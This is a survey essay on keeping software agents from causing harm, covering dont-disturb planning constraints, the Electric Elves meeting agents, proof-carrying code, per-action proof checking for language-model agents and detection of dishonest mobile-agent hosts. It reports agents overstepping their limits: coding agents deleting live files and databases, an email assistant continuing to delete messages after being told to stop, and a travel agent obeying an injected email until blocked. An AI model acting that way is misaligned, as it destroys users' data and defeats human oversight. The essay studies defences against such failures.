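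They then gave reasons to doubt their own suggestion. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so its tidying might undo something they want. It also can't easily tell when they have finished, so it might compress a file that Sam still needs. They thought users would find such an agent extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

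### The Electric Elves

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that started running in June 2000 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. It gave agents some authority over the researchers' own working lives. Each person had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which followed its user's location through calendars, computer activity and satellite positioning. Friday could delay a meeting if the user was running late, volunteer the user to give a talk, or order lunch.

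The first version of Friday learned from its user, much as Maes's agents did. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains that Friday recorded about a dozen features of each situation, then asked what the user wanted to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to learn one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask.

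The trouble started when users didn't reply. Friday waited indefinitely, and so did the colleagues who had already gathered for the meeting. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. This produced four memorable errors:

- Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
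- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- An agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The time limit was a poor safeguard because it let the agent decide in the same cases it had learned to leave to its user. The repeated delays had a different cause. Friday applied a learned rule correctly each time but did not account for the nuisance to everybody else.

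The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the situations an agent may face, its possible actions, the probability of each result, and the rewards and penalties. A program can use it to calculate the best action in every situation. In Friday's model, the value of a decision was its expected quality minus a penalty for making people wait for it. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once had a value of 14.8. Asking the user and waiting as long as necessary had a value of −277, because the user might never answer. Asking and then making the decision itself if no answer came had a value of 41.9.

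Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy that the model produced. Five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks an absent user what to do. It keeps waiting at the starting time, and if the user still hasn't arrived five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes. A delay gives the user more time to reply and is much easier to correct than a cancellation. Weld and Etzioni had avoided numerical scores because the search could become too large, but Friday's problem was small enough to use them, with 2,800 possible states for each meeting.

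A score still allows any action if the expected benefit is high enough, and it depends on the designer's estimates. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), replying to Weld and Etzioni in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, argued that people want guarantees that may go beyond the designer's original idea of good behaviour. They added four types of constraint, which forbid or require particular states or actions. Under the agent's policy, a forbidden state must have a probability of zero, and a required state must have a probability of one. The rules for actions are similar. For example, if an action is forbidden in some situation, there must be zero probability that the agent reaches that situation and then takes the action.

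Scerri and colleagues report that some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Users could also require an agent to ask them what to do in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would answer. If a user has forbidden every action in some state, the agent must avoid any earlier action that might lead to that state. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm for enforcing these constraints is correct.

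Their method improves on Weld and Etzioni's by allowing for actions with uncertain results, but it loses the guarantee that constraints are consistent, since a user can forbid a state with one constraint and require it with another. The proof also depends on the model's probabilities. If the designer has wrongly given an event a probability of zero, the agent will do nothing to avoid it.

The new version of Friday worked well, monitoring nearly 700 meetings over seven months without repeating any of the four errors. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the agent was usually responsible for at least half of those delays. This is better evidence than Maes's simulations could provide, because real people relied on the agents every day. But there were only about ten users, all in one research group, including some of the agents' designers.

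The results also provide little evidence about the users' constraints. Scerri and colleagues attribute the improvement to the penalties in the model, such as the large one for wrongly cancelling a meeting. The closest thing to a prohibition in their account came from the designers, who assigned an infinite penalty to delaying the same meeting a fourth time.

No one's list of harms covered everything users came to dislike. Some felt they had less privacy once their agents posted their location on a web page, and some started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late. A later review, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008), counts privacy and office social norms among the problems the project had not anticipated.

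### Language-model agents that deleted data

In September 2026 a software developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had destroyed the files he was working on. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he had asked for 11 repairs to programs for analysing stock options. He told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, an instruction much like a dont-disturb constraint written in ordinary English. Ten of the repairs went smoothly.

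The last task required the agent to replace an old test copy of the files. The copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a deletion script designed not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but the protection didn't work on junctions. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. The agent had meant to delete only the other 7,332.

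The agent seems to have tried to obey the instruction, since it included a protection against following links, but it was wrong about what the script would do. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have made the same mistake if its description of the delete command had left out junctions, because it can only test the effects in that description. With an accurate description, it could have avoided the problem by removing the junctions before emptying the folder. A proof about the script's code would also have depended on knowing how the Windows delete command treats junctions.

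The developer's backup failed too. He kept his project's history in Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, but the Git data was on the same computer and the script deleted most of it. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover their contents. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a copy on tape protects paper.tex because the delete command can't reach the tape. A rule that accepted any copy as a backup would have counted the developer's files as safe.

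Other agents have been wrong about the initial state. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. A constraint against deleting live databases would not have helped if the agent had checked it against the same mistaken belief. These accidents can also happen too quickly for anyone to step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in the programming tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds.

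An instruction sometimes has no effect. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an assistant called OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it worked correctly. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that when she moved it to her real mailbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. In Weld and Etzioni's planner, the constraint is part of the procedure that builds the plan, so the planner can't add an action without testing it against the constraint. A language model receives an order to stop as more text and may not act on it. Permissions set outside the model, such as read-only access to the live files, still apply if the model misinterprets the order or doesn't follow it.

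Researchers now call this kind of damage a negative side effect. Having to list harms in advance is still a problem, because people use agents in such varied settings that designers can't foresee every side effect. Agents often have to learn about some of them after they are deployed.

Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) argue that agents will inevitably meet situations in which no course of action fully satisfies all their procedures, laws, norms and goals. They want agents to construct several possible courses of action, evaluate them and justify the choice. Weld and Etzioni's agent could always satisfy its dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing. That does not work for an agent with duties. If an agent has to pay a bill by Friday but must not spend more than the account holds, doing nothing would leave the bill unpaid.

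Refusal is also still a research topic. *The 5th Workshop on Rebellious and Disobedient Agents in AI*, RaD-AI's call for papers for a 2026 conference, covers when and how an agent should refuse. One of its examples is training language models to avoid harmful output. That training mostly teaches a model to recognise harmful requests. It would not have saved the developer's files, because the request for a fresh test copy was harmless.

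## Proofs that an agent's code obeys a policy

A planner that refuses harmful plans protects its user but offers little reassurance to anyone else. When a mobile agent arrives at an airline's computer, the airline sees only a stranger's program, which may crash the computer or read other customers' data. The airline has no time to study thousands of machine instructions before running it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed giving this work to the program's supplier, who would attach a mathematical proof that the program obeys the host's rules. The host would only have to check the proof.

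### Signatures, sandboxes and state appraisal

Hosts already had simpler defences, such as digital signatures, which let them confirm who made a program and that nobody has changed it since. Necula, in the 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, considered signatures a weak defence because even trusted people can make mistakes or act maliciously.

A sandbox limits what a program can do while it runs. Safe-Tcl, a restricted form of the scripting language Tcl, removed dangerous commands, such as opening files, and let the host supply limited versions of them. Java checked a program's data types before running it and made other checks during the run, such as whether the program stayed within the bounds of a list. In *D'Agents*, Gray, Kotz and colleagues describe a system from Dartmouth College that used both defences. It confirmed the identity of an agent's owner, decided from this what the agent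 could use, and enforced the decision with a secure environment for each of three programming languages.

Checking a program as it runs slows it down, and sandboxes tend to enforce general rules. Necula and Lee imagined a host that keeps a table of records and lets a visiting program change its own record only if a tag beside the record isn't zero. Java's type system couldn't express a rule like that.

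A mobile agent also changes as it travels, because it collects prices and crosses sites off its list. Its maker can sign the code, which stays the same, but can't sign data that will differ at every stop. To deal with this, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996) proposed state appraisal, in which the agent carries a function that examines its current data and calculates which privileges it should have.

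Suppose an agent is buying a flight to Boston for no more than $400. Its appraisal function could confirm that the limit in its memory is still $400 and that the fare it has chosen is the lowest it has collected. If both are true, the agent gets permission to pay. If the limit has become $4,000, it gets permission only to return home. But the function detects only changes that break one of its written rules. If a dishonest airline erases a rival's $310 offer, $380 becomes the lowest fare in the agent's data, and the agent still gets permission to pay.

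### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee called their method proof-carrying code. It has four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, called a verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe. It also contains the rules of inference that a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the host promises will be true when it starts the program.
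2. The producer applies the procedure to the program, finds a proof of the resulting statement, and sends the code and proof together.
3. The host applies the same procedure to the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes the statement it has just derived.
4. If the check succeeds, the host can run the program as often as it likes without checking anything else.

An airline might let visiting agents read a list of fares stored in an array, a row of memory cells numbered from 0. The cells after the last fare contain passengers' card numbers, so the airline's policy allows an agent to read cell k only if 0 ≤ k < n, where n is the number of fares. The policy's precondition is that n is at least 8. One agent's program sets i to 5, adds 1, reads cell i and stops.

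The procedure works backwards from the end, calculating what must be true before each instruction:

| Instruction | What must be true before it |
| --- | --- |
| 4. Stop | Nothing |
| 3. Read fare i | 0 ≤ i < n |
| 2. Add 1 to i | 0 ≤ i + 1 < n |
| 1. Set i to 5 | 0 ≤ 6 < n |

When an instruction changes i, the procedure replaces i with the new value in the condition below. The complete statement is that if n ≥ 8, then 0 ≤ 6 < n. The proof takes three steps: 0 ≤ 6, 6 < 8, and therefore 6 < n, because n ≥ 8. The checker confirms that each step follows a permitted rule and that the conclusion matches the statement.

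Finding this proof is almost as easy as checking it, but the difference grows once a program contains a loop. Suppose the agent starts with i = 0 and, for as long as i < n, reads fare i and adds 1 to i. The host can't check the loop one fare at a time, since n could be any number from 8 upwards. The producer has to find a loop invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every round. Here "i is at least 0" is enough. The checker only needs to confirm that the invariant is true before the first round, that together with i < n it makes each read safe, and that it is still true after the agent adds 1 to i.

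In a complicated program, finding a suitable invariant may take a lot of ingenuity. No automatic method can settle every statement in the logic that Necula and Lee used. A producer who can't complete the proof can add a test to the program, such as checking that i < n just before a read. This makes the proof easier but slows the program.

Suppose someone alters the agent on its way to the airline. If they change the 5 to a 9, the host derives the statement 0 ≤ 10 < n. The attached proof doesn't establish this, and no other proof could, because there may be only eight fares. If they replace the first two instructions with "set i to 6", the statement stays the same, so the old proof still works, and the program is still safe.

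An attacker could also change the 5 to a 2 and write a new proof to match. The airline would rightly accept the agent, because reading fare 3 does the airline no harm, but the agent's owner would get the wrong fare. The programs are therefore tamper-proof only from the host's point of view, although Necula and Lee described them as completely tamper-proof. A report on mobile agents by NIST, the US standards institute, likewise listed proof-carrying code among the ways to protect the host and dealt with protecting the agent separately.

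### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. A filter runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a faulty one can do serious damage. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte working area, and write only to the working area. The filter could jump only forwards in its own code, which guaranteed that it would finish.

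They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, a readable form of machine code, for a DEC Alpha workstation:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
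| TCP packets sent to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. When the proving program could find a proof unaided, it took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking the proof. Sometimes it could not finish until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. The checker was much simpler, at about five pages of code, so a suspicious host operator could write their own.

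Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at their university. The proof-carrying filters took between 0.08 and about 0.2 microseconds per packet. The standard BSD Packet Filter, which interprets a filter's instructions and checks them as it runs, took between 0.78 and 1.92 microseconds. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts a check before each risky memory operation.

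Checking the proof made the filters slower to start. The TCP filter made up the lost time after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD version, and after 28,000 compared with the one using fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took less than half a minute in both cases.

The longest of these filters had 47 instructions, and none contained a loop. Necula and Lee also certified a checksum routine that contained a loop and ran twice as fast as the operating system's version, but they had to write the loop's invariant themselves. They considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of a program, though this didn't happen in their examples.

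The method later handled much larger programs. Necula's later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a version with about 150 proof rules for Java's type system. The chapter treats Java's own checker as a simple relative of the method, because Java programs carry data type declarations that make them easier to check. A modest form of proof-carrying code was therefore already running on millions of computers, although it covered little beyond the correct use of data types.

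### When an agent learns after the check

A proof about a program may no longer apply once the program changes, which is a problem for agents that learn. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (about 2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory worked out which kinds of learning are safe. The title alludes to Weld and Etzioni's paper on Asimov's first law, and Gordon presented the work as an answer to their call to arms.

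Gordon's agents follow plans made of a fixed number of states connected by arrows. Each arrow's condition is the set of actions that take the agent along it. A program called a model checker searches everything the plan allows and reports any violation of a required property. Gordon studied two types of property. An invariance property requires that something never happens, such as a shopping agent sending a card number to an unknown site. A response property requires that one event eventually follows another, such as the agent filing a receipt after each payment.

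Suppose a plan has passed the check and the agent then changes it. These are Gordon's results for a single plan:

| Change to the plan | "Never" properties | "Eventually" properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove an arrow or narrow its condition | Still true | Still true |
| Move part of a condition to another existing arrow from the same state | Still true | May fail |
| Add an arrow or widen a condition | May fail | May fail |

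Removing an arrow is safe because it only takes away possible courses of action, and if all of them obeyed the rules before, the remaining ones still do. Moving a condition doesn't make any new action possible, so an agent that could never send the card number to an unknown site still can't. But moving a condition may create a loop in which the agent, after paying, keeps returning to the same state and never files the receipt. Adding an arrow can introduce a forbidden action directly.

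Removing arrows can leave a plan that counts as obeying the rules but is useless. Gordon's definitions cover only courses of action that continue forever, so a plan that reaches a dead end after each payment would count as obeying the rule about receipts. A plan that allows nothing at all would satisfy every rule, much as an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. Gordon noted that the learner has to check separately that its new plan can still do something useful.

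When several agents cooperate but each follows its own plan, only removing arrows and narrowing conditions are safe without another check. For the other changes, Gordon designed faster checks that examine only what the change could affect. One experiment used three randomly generated plans of 45 states each and widened a condition. A complete check of an "eventually" property took about 48 minutes on average, while the fast check took six millionths of a second. The fast check never approves a change that breaks the property, but half of its verdicts were wrong because it rejected safe changes. This could be acceptable, since an agent can try a great many other changes in the time a complete check takes.

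The method doesn't cover plans that involve chance or properties with deadlines. A policy can require an agent to file a receipt eventually after a payment, but not by a certain date, so an agent that files it ten years later still complies.

### What a formal policy leaves out

A proof shows only that an agent's code obeys the policy. The airline's policy keeps agents away from passengers' card numbers, but an agent that reads fare 6 and reports it as the cheapest without looking at any others would still pass the check. A packet filter that rejects every packet would also satisfy Necula and Lee's safety policy, even though it would be useless.

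The agent's principal could also write a policy. "Spend no more than $400" is easy to express formally. "Choose the cheapest direct flight in this list" can be expressed too, as a requirement that no direct flight in the list costs less than the chosen one. But there is no agreed formal statement of "buy what I would want". A traveller might pay $20 more to avoid leaving at five in the morning, but not $100, unless they have an important meeting that afternoon. They may not know their preference until they see the choices. An engineer could give each consideration a numerical weight, but the weights would be guesses, and the proof would show only that the agent had followed them.

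Language models can translate ordinary requests into formal ones, but they often get the meaning wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. The figure could be very different for other tasks, and the reviewers gave most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty. Mistranslations are hard to notice because a proof of the wrong statement can still pass the checker.

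### Proofs for each action of a language-model agent

Necula and Lee's method needs a program whose behaviour someone can analyse. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on whatever text it has just received, so nobody knows how to prove that it will always obey a policy. Researchers have revived the method by requiring a proof for each action instead.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which two parties sign a formal contract and the agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock. The agent can affect the outside world only by calling the tools the contract provides, such as one for booking hotels. With each call, it must supply a proof that the action will comply with the contract. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. If it isn't,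 the agent gets an error message and can try again.

To work out the statement, the Airlock uses a model of each tool, which lists the states of the world that a call might lead to. If C is the set of states that satisfy the contract, a call with input i from state s has to meet this condition:

for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)

Here D(i, s, s′) means that the tool's model allows state s′ during or after the call. The agent may not see the whole state, so it must prove the condition for every state s that satisfies the contract and is consistent with what it sees. It must also prove that the model allows at least one result. Otherwise, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no results to violate the contract.

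In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds a €300 fee and pays it to the agency when the agent proves that the bookings and visa are complete.

In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking obeys the policy. It requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times, then books a hotel rated 8 for €900. If it tried to spend another €1,200 on the remaining nights, it would have to prove that 900 + 1,200 ≤ 2,000, which is false. Later, the agent receives an e-mail, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to a different address.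 The agent tries to comply, but it can't prove that the address is on the approved list, so the Airlock blocks the call without having to recognise the e-mail as an attack.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, however malicious the agent is, and wrote the theory in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The guarantee depends on the Airlock's software, the proof checker and the models of the tools. If the model of the booking tool left out a cancellation fee, the agent could prove that it was within budget and still overspend. The researchers list a design, theorems and machine-checked proofs as their contributions, but no trial of working agents.

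A formula can capture only some of a family's wishes. Nobody can define a hotel that suits a family, so the parties to the contract choose a language model in advance to rate hotels from photographs and reviews, and agree to treat its ratings as true. A bad hotel with flattering photographs could therefore qualify. So could a hotel that pays a commission and has a rating of 7, even if a better one next door costs half as much. The family could add a condition against this, but Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcing a contract can't fix one that specifies the wrong thing.

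*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives experimental evidence for a similar system, which also leaves the language model unverified and uses Lean to check each action the model proposes. A small program blocks an action unless Lean accepts a proof that it meets its preconditions and postconditions. The proofs for single steps can be combined into one for the whole sequence. Like the Airlock, the system depends on an accurate formal description of the actions and on someone having written the right conditions.

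Koomullil tested the system in a controlled file system by inserting unsafe actions for the agent to propose. It blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and didn't block any legitimate deletions. Koomullil's target was 95%. The remaining third of the unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them, not because the proof checker failed, and the system's log showed which conditions needed extending. Weld and Etzioni's users faced the same difficulty, because they had to list every kind of harm in advance.

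Better results are possible when the rules fit the attacks. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic solver to check each action against fixed rules, so the agent didn't have to supply a proof. In their tests on money transfers and theft of company data, no attack succeeded, no legitimate action was blocked, and the core check took an average of 0.44 milliseconds. But tests on two scenarios give little evidence of how well the system would prevent harms that nobody thought to include in the rules.

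Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that handle transactions for customers, in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is only one study, but the travel contract also has to allow for the agent failing at its task. If the agent can't find an acceptable hotel within 30 days, the Airlock returns the family's €300 and they have no trip.

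## Detecting whether another machine ran an agent correctly

A proof attached to an agent's code can reassure the operator of the host, the computer that runs the agent, but it doesn't help the agent's principal if that operator is dishonest. A host can read or change everything the agent carries, or ignore the agent's instructions. *Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) illustrates the danger with an agent that compares the fares of two competing airlines.

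### An agent between two airlines

A travel agency writes the agent, and a customer sends it to United Airlines' server, where it looks up flights and stores the results. The agent then moves to American Airlines' server, does the same, compares the fares, and reserves seats with the airline it chooses. Farmer and colleagues expected each airline to give true information about its own flights, because each wants the sale. But each can also interfere with the agent's dealings with its rival.

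American could raise United's fares in the agent's memory before the agent compares them. It could also make the agent skip ahead to the part of its program that books with American. United gets the agent first and can't see American's fares, but it can change the number of seats from two to 100. If American is cheaper, the agent reserves 100 seats there, American's flight appears full, and later customers have to fly with United.

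Farmer and colleagues drew three design principles from these attacks:

- In many of the most natural uses of mobile agents, designers cannot expect the participants to trust one another.
- An agent should make its critical decisions on a neutral host that its principal trusts.
- The sender should cryptographically seal the parts of the agent that never change, such as the number of seats.

A seal on the number of seats would defeat United's trick, as long as American checked the seal. Moving the decision to a neutral host stops American from skipping the comparison, but American can still alter United's fares before the agent leaves, so the fares need separate protection.

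### Eight goals that looked impossible

Farmer and colleagues also listed what they thought nobody could guarantee when the participants distrust each other:

| Goal | Why it looked impossible |
| --- | --- |
| Know that nobody has tampered with the host's software | The operator won't let outsiders inspect the machine, could tamper with any inspection program they send, and can design the changes so that tests miss them |
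| Know that the host runs the agent correctly | The agent is only data to the host, and the sender doesn't know the right answer in advance |
| Make the host finish running the agent | The host can stop whenever it likes |
| Make the host send the agent where it asks to go | The host can keep the agent or send it elsewhere |
| Keep the agent's code and data private | The host has to read them to run the agent |
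| Let the agent carry a key or card number | Any host on which the agent can use the secret can copy it |
| Let two agents communicate privately | Their keys would be safe only on trusted hosts, and trusted hosts can encrypt the messages themselves |
| Tell an agent from its clone | Both have the same signed parts, and a host can alter the rest |

They allowed some exceptions. A large organisation such as the US Department of Defense might run a system whose hosts could all trust each other. An agent could also encrypt a fare so that only its owner could read it, if the agent didn't need the fare again before returning. Because an agent couldn't safely carry a card number, they expected it only to reserve seats, and the customer to pay separately.

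An owner who already knew the answer wouldn't need to send the agent, so there is nothing to compare the result with in advance. But once the agent is back, an owner who knows what the host told it can repeat the calculation. Several later methods rely on this to expose hosts that may have run an agent incorrectly, though they can't force a host to run one correctly.

### Replaying a signed record

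Vigna (1998), in *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, proposed that each host keep a record, or trace, of the agent's run. The method uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that almost certainly change if the data changes. It works as follows:

1. While the agent runs, the host records every value that reaches the agent from outside, such as a fare from the airline's database.
2. When the agent leaves, the host signs a hash of the trace and a hash of the agent's resulting state. It sends these to the next host with the agent, but keeps the trace.
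3. The next host signs a message confirming the state it received, so that it can't later claim to have received a different one.
4. If the owner suspects fraud after the agent returns, they ask each host for its trace, check it against the signed hash, and run the agent again with the recorded values. If the resulting state doesn't match the hash that the host signed, the host cheated.

Suppose the agent reaches American with United's $310 as the best fare so far, and American's lowest fare is $380. The agent's program replaces the best fare only when it finds a lower one. If American changes the best fare to its own $380, the owner can detect the change by replaying the run from American's trace. The replay starts at $310, takes in $380, and ends at $310, which doesn't match the state that American signed.

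American can avoid detection by recording a $300 fare that it does not intend to honour. The replay then matches the result, because the owner has only American's own record of what its database contained.

Honest hosts have to store their traces, which grow with every step. To check a trace, the owner has to repeat the whole computation. Claessens and colleagues add that complete traces are burdensome to transmit, so hosts send only hashes unless the owner asks for more. The owner also needs a reason to be suspicious, and by the time they check, the agent may already have acted on a false result at other hosts.

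### Checking at every stop

*A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000) generalised the idea. A reference state is the state an agent would have if an honest host had run it from the same starting point with the same inputs. An owner can detect an attack by comparing this with the agent's actual state. The framework let programmers choose when to compare the two, what data to use, and how thorough to be.

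The weakest checks are rules about the agent's final state, similar to state appraisal. For example, the money spent plus the money left must equal the money at the start. This rule takes little computation to check, but it still holds if a host makes the agent buy something its owner didn't want.

Hohl's own protocol is stricter. Each host passes on the agent's starting state, the inputs it received and its final state, with signatures, and the next host reruns the session before doing anything else. This keeps the agent from running for long in a corrupted state, and the check doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem first. Sessions on hosts the owner trusts need no check. If the check fails, the owner gets the complete altered state, which is better evidence of damage than a hash.

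Hohl measured how much protection slowed agents that visited three hosts, of which only the middle one was untrusted. For agents that spent nearly all their time computing, protection made the trip 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. For agents that did little computing, the extra signing and comparing had a larger effect, making the trip 1.9 to 2.2 times as long. These figures exclude the time needed to send the extra code over a network.

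Two dishonest hosts in a row can defeat this protocol, since one of them checks the other. It also can't detect a host that only reads the agent's data, because reading doesn't change the agent's state. Signed inputs would help when a host passes on somebody else's data, such as a hotel's price, but less when the host is the source, as when American Airlines quotes its own fares. The signature would stop the airline from denying that it had quoted $300, but the agent's owner would still have to make it sell the seat at that price.

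Repeated runs are harder to deal with. Hohl described a host that runs two copies of an agent, makes one of them buy something, and sends the other on with a flawless history. Claessens and colleagues noted that methods of this kind don't prevent a host from running an agent several times with different inputs. An airline could offer a negotiating agent a seat at $350, start again at $375, and continue until it found the highest price the agent would accept. The trace of the final run would be correct. Hohl suggested making everyone deal with the agent through a trusted third party, which could log what the agent did.

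### Sending copies and taking a vote

In 1996, Minsky and colleagues proposed a different approach, borrowed from the design of systems that survive hardware failures. As Hohl describes it, the owner has several independent hosts run each stage of the agent's trip at the same time. Each host sends its resulting state to all the hosts of the next stage, which continue with the most common result, so nobody has to keep a trace or repeat the work later. With five hosts at a stage, the agent continues correctly even if two of them are dishonest and collude.

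This method requires five runs instead of one, and the hosts must have the same data without sharing an interest in cheating. That is plausible for a public weather archive copied by several universities, but much less so for an airline's fares, because every server that holds American's current fares probably belongs to American or depends on it for the data. Five servers that ran the agent correctly on the same false fare would agree on the wrong answer. Each extra host is also another place where someone can read what the agent carries.

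### Linking the offers together

The owner can also leave the agent's execution unchecked and protect only the data it collects. An early scheme by Bennet Yee gave the agent a list of secret keys. The agent sealed each offer it collected with a different key, then destroyed that key. Zhou, Onieva and Lopez point out in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* that a dishonest host could copy the remaining keys before the agent destroyed them. If the agent later returned to that host or visited one of its partners, the host or partner could rewrite the offers collected in between.

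Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998), in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, replaced the list of keys with a chain. Each host signs its offer and encrypts it so that only the owner can read it. The host also adds a hash that ties the offer to the previous one and to the next host's name, and it creates and certifies a signing key for the next host. Later hosts can check that the chain is intact without reading the offers. This takes far less work than replaying the agent, but the agent can't read the encrypted offers either, so the owner has to compare them after the agent returns.

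For example, an agent might visit airlines A, B, C and D in that order and get the best offer from B. If D deletes only B's offer, the links no longer fit and the owner notices. But D can ask A for help. A makes a new version of its link that names D as the next host, and D deletes the offers from B and C. The chain now runs from A to D without a visible gap. A single host that the agent visits twice can do the same thing.

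In 2002 Cheng and Wei tried to fix this by requiring each host to have the previous host countersign its offer, which that host would do only once. A could then not replace its link without its predecessor's help. Two years later, Zhou and colleagues showed that this failed when the agent went to a neighbouring host and came straight back. Their repair ties each offer to the signatures of the two previous hosts and resists collusion between any two hosts, but two neighbouring hosts could still help a later one remove the offers in between. The repair also requires an extra exchange of messages at every stop and reveals each host's identity to the next two.

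Roth (2002) reported that several protocols for mobile agents were open to interleaving attacks, in which an attacker reuses messages from one run of a protocol in another. For example, a dishonest host might send out its own agent to collect a genuine signed offer from an airline, then attach that offer to somebody else's agent. The signature would be valid, even though the airline had made the offer to a different customer. The obvious defence is to bind every offer to one run of one agent, and Roth published versions of the protocols designed to resist the attack. In another article, Roth (2002) warned that flaws in protocols can go unnoticed for a long time, and that researchers had put much more effort into inventing such protocols than into breaking them.

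### Catching hosts that skip the work

Some hosts don't care what the answer is and only want to be paid for work they haven't done. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* (Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, 1999) addresses this problem for large calculations that a manager divides among many strangers' computers.

The system automatically splits a program into short units and saves the program's state at the end of each. The worker sends the verifier a hash of every saved state. The verifier waits for these hashes before picking units at random, because a worker who knew the picks in advance could run only those units. The verifier then asks for the state at the start of each picked unit, loads it, runs the unit, and compares the hash of the resulting state with the one the worker sent for the end of that unit.

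If a fraction *c* of the units are wrong and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one wrong unit is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ

The same formula applies to whole tasks. Suppose a host cheats on 10% of its tasks and the owner reruns 20 of them, chosen at random. Each rerun has a 0.9 chance of checking an honest task, so the owner misses all the cheating with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and catches the host about 88% of the time. With 44 reruns, the owner catches the host 99% of the time. These figures depend very little on the total number of tasks, so 20 reruns work about as well for 10,000 tasks as for 1,000.

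If the host cheats on only 1% of its tasks, 20 reruns catch it 18% of the time, and if it cheats on 0.1%, about 2% of the time. Spot checks therefore work well against a host that often skips work, but poorly against one that cheats only on a single valuable booking.

Monrose and colleagues showed why it helps to check small pieces of many jobs. Suppose a worker has 100 jobs of 100 units each and wants to skip 5% of the work. If the verifier reruns one whole job, the worker does best to skip five jobs completely, and the verifier catches it 5% of the time. If the verifier instead checks one unit from every job, which is the same amount of checking, the worker does best to skip five units in each job, and the verifier catches it 99.4% of the time.

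In a trial by Monrose and colleagues, computers searched for a secret number in a small encryption problem. One computer took 277 seconds without monitoring. A single monitored worker took 458 seconds when it saved its state after every tenth of the job, and 1,452 seconds when it saved every step. Checking a random 10% of one worker's states took 109 seconds, about 40% of the unmonitored time. The researchers blamed much of the overhead on the Java debugging tools they had used.

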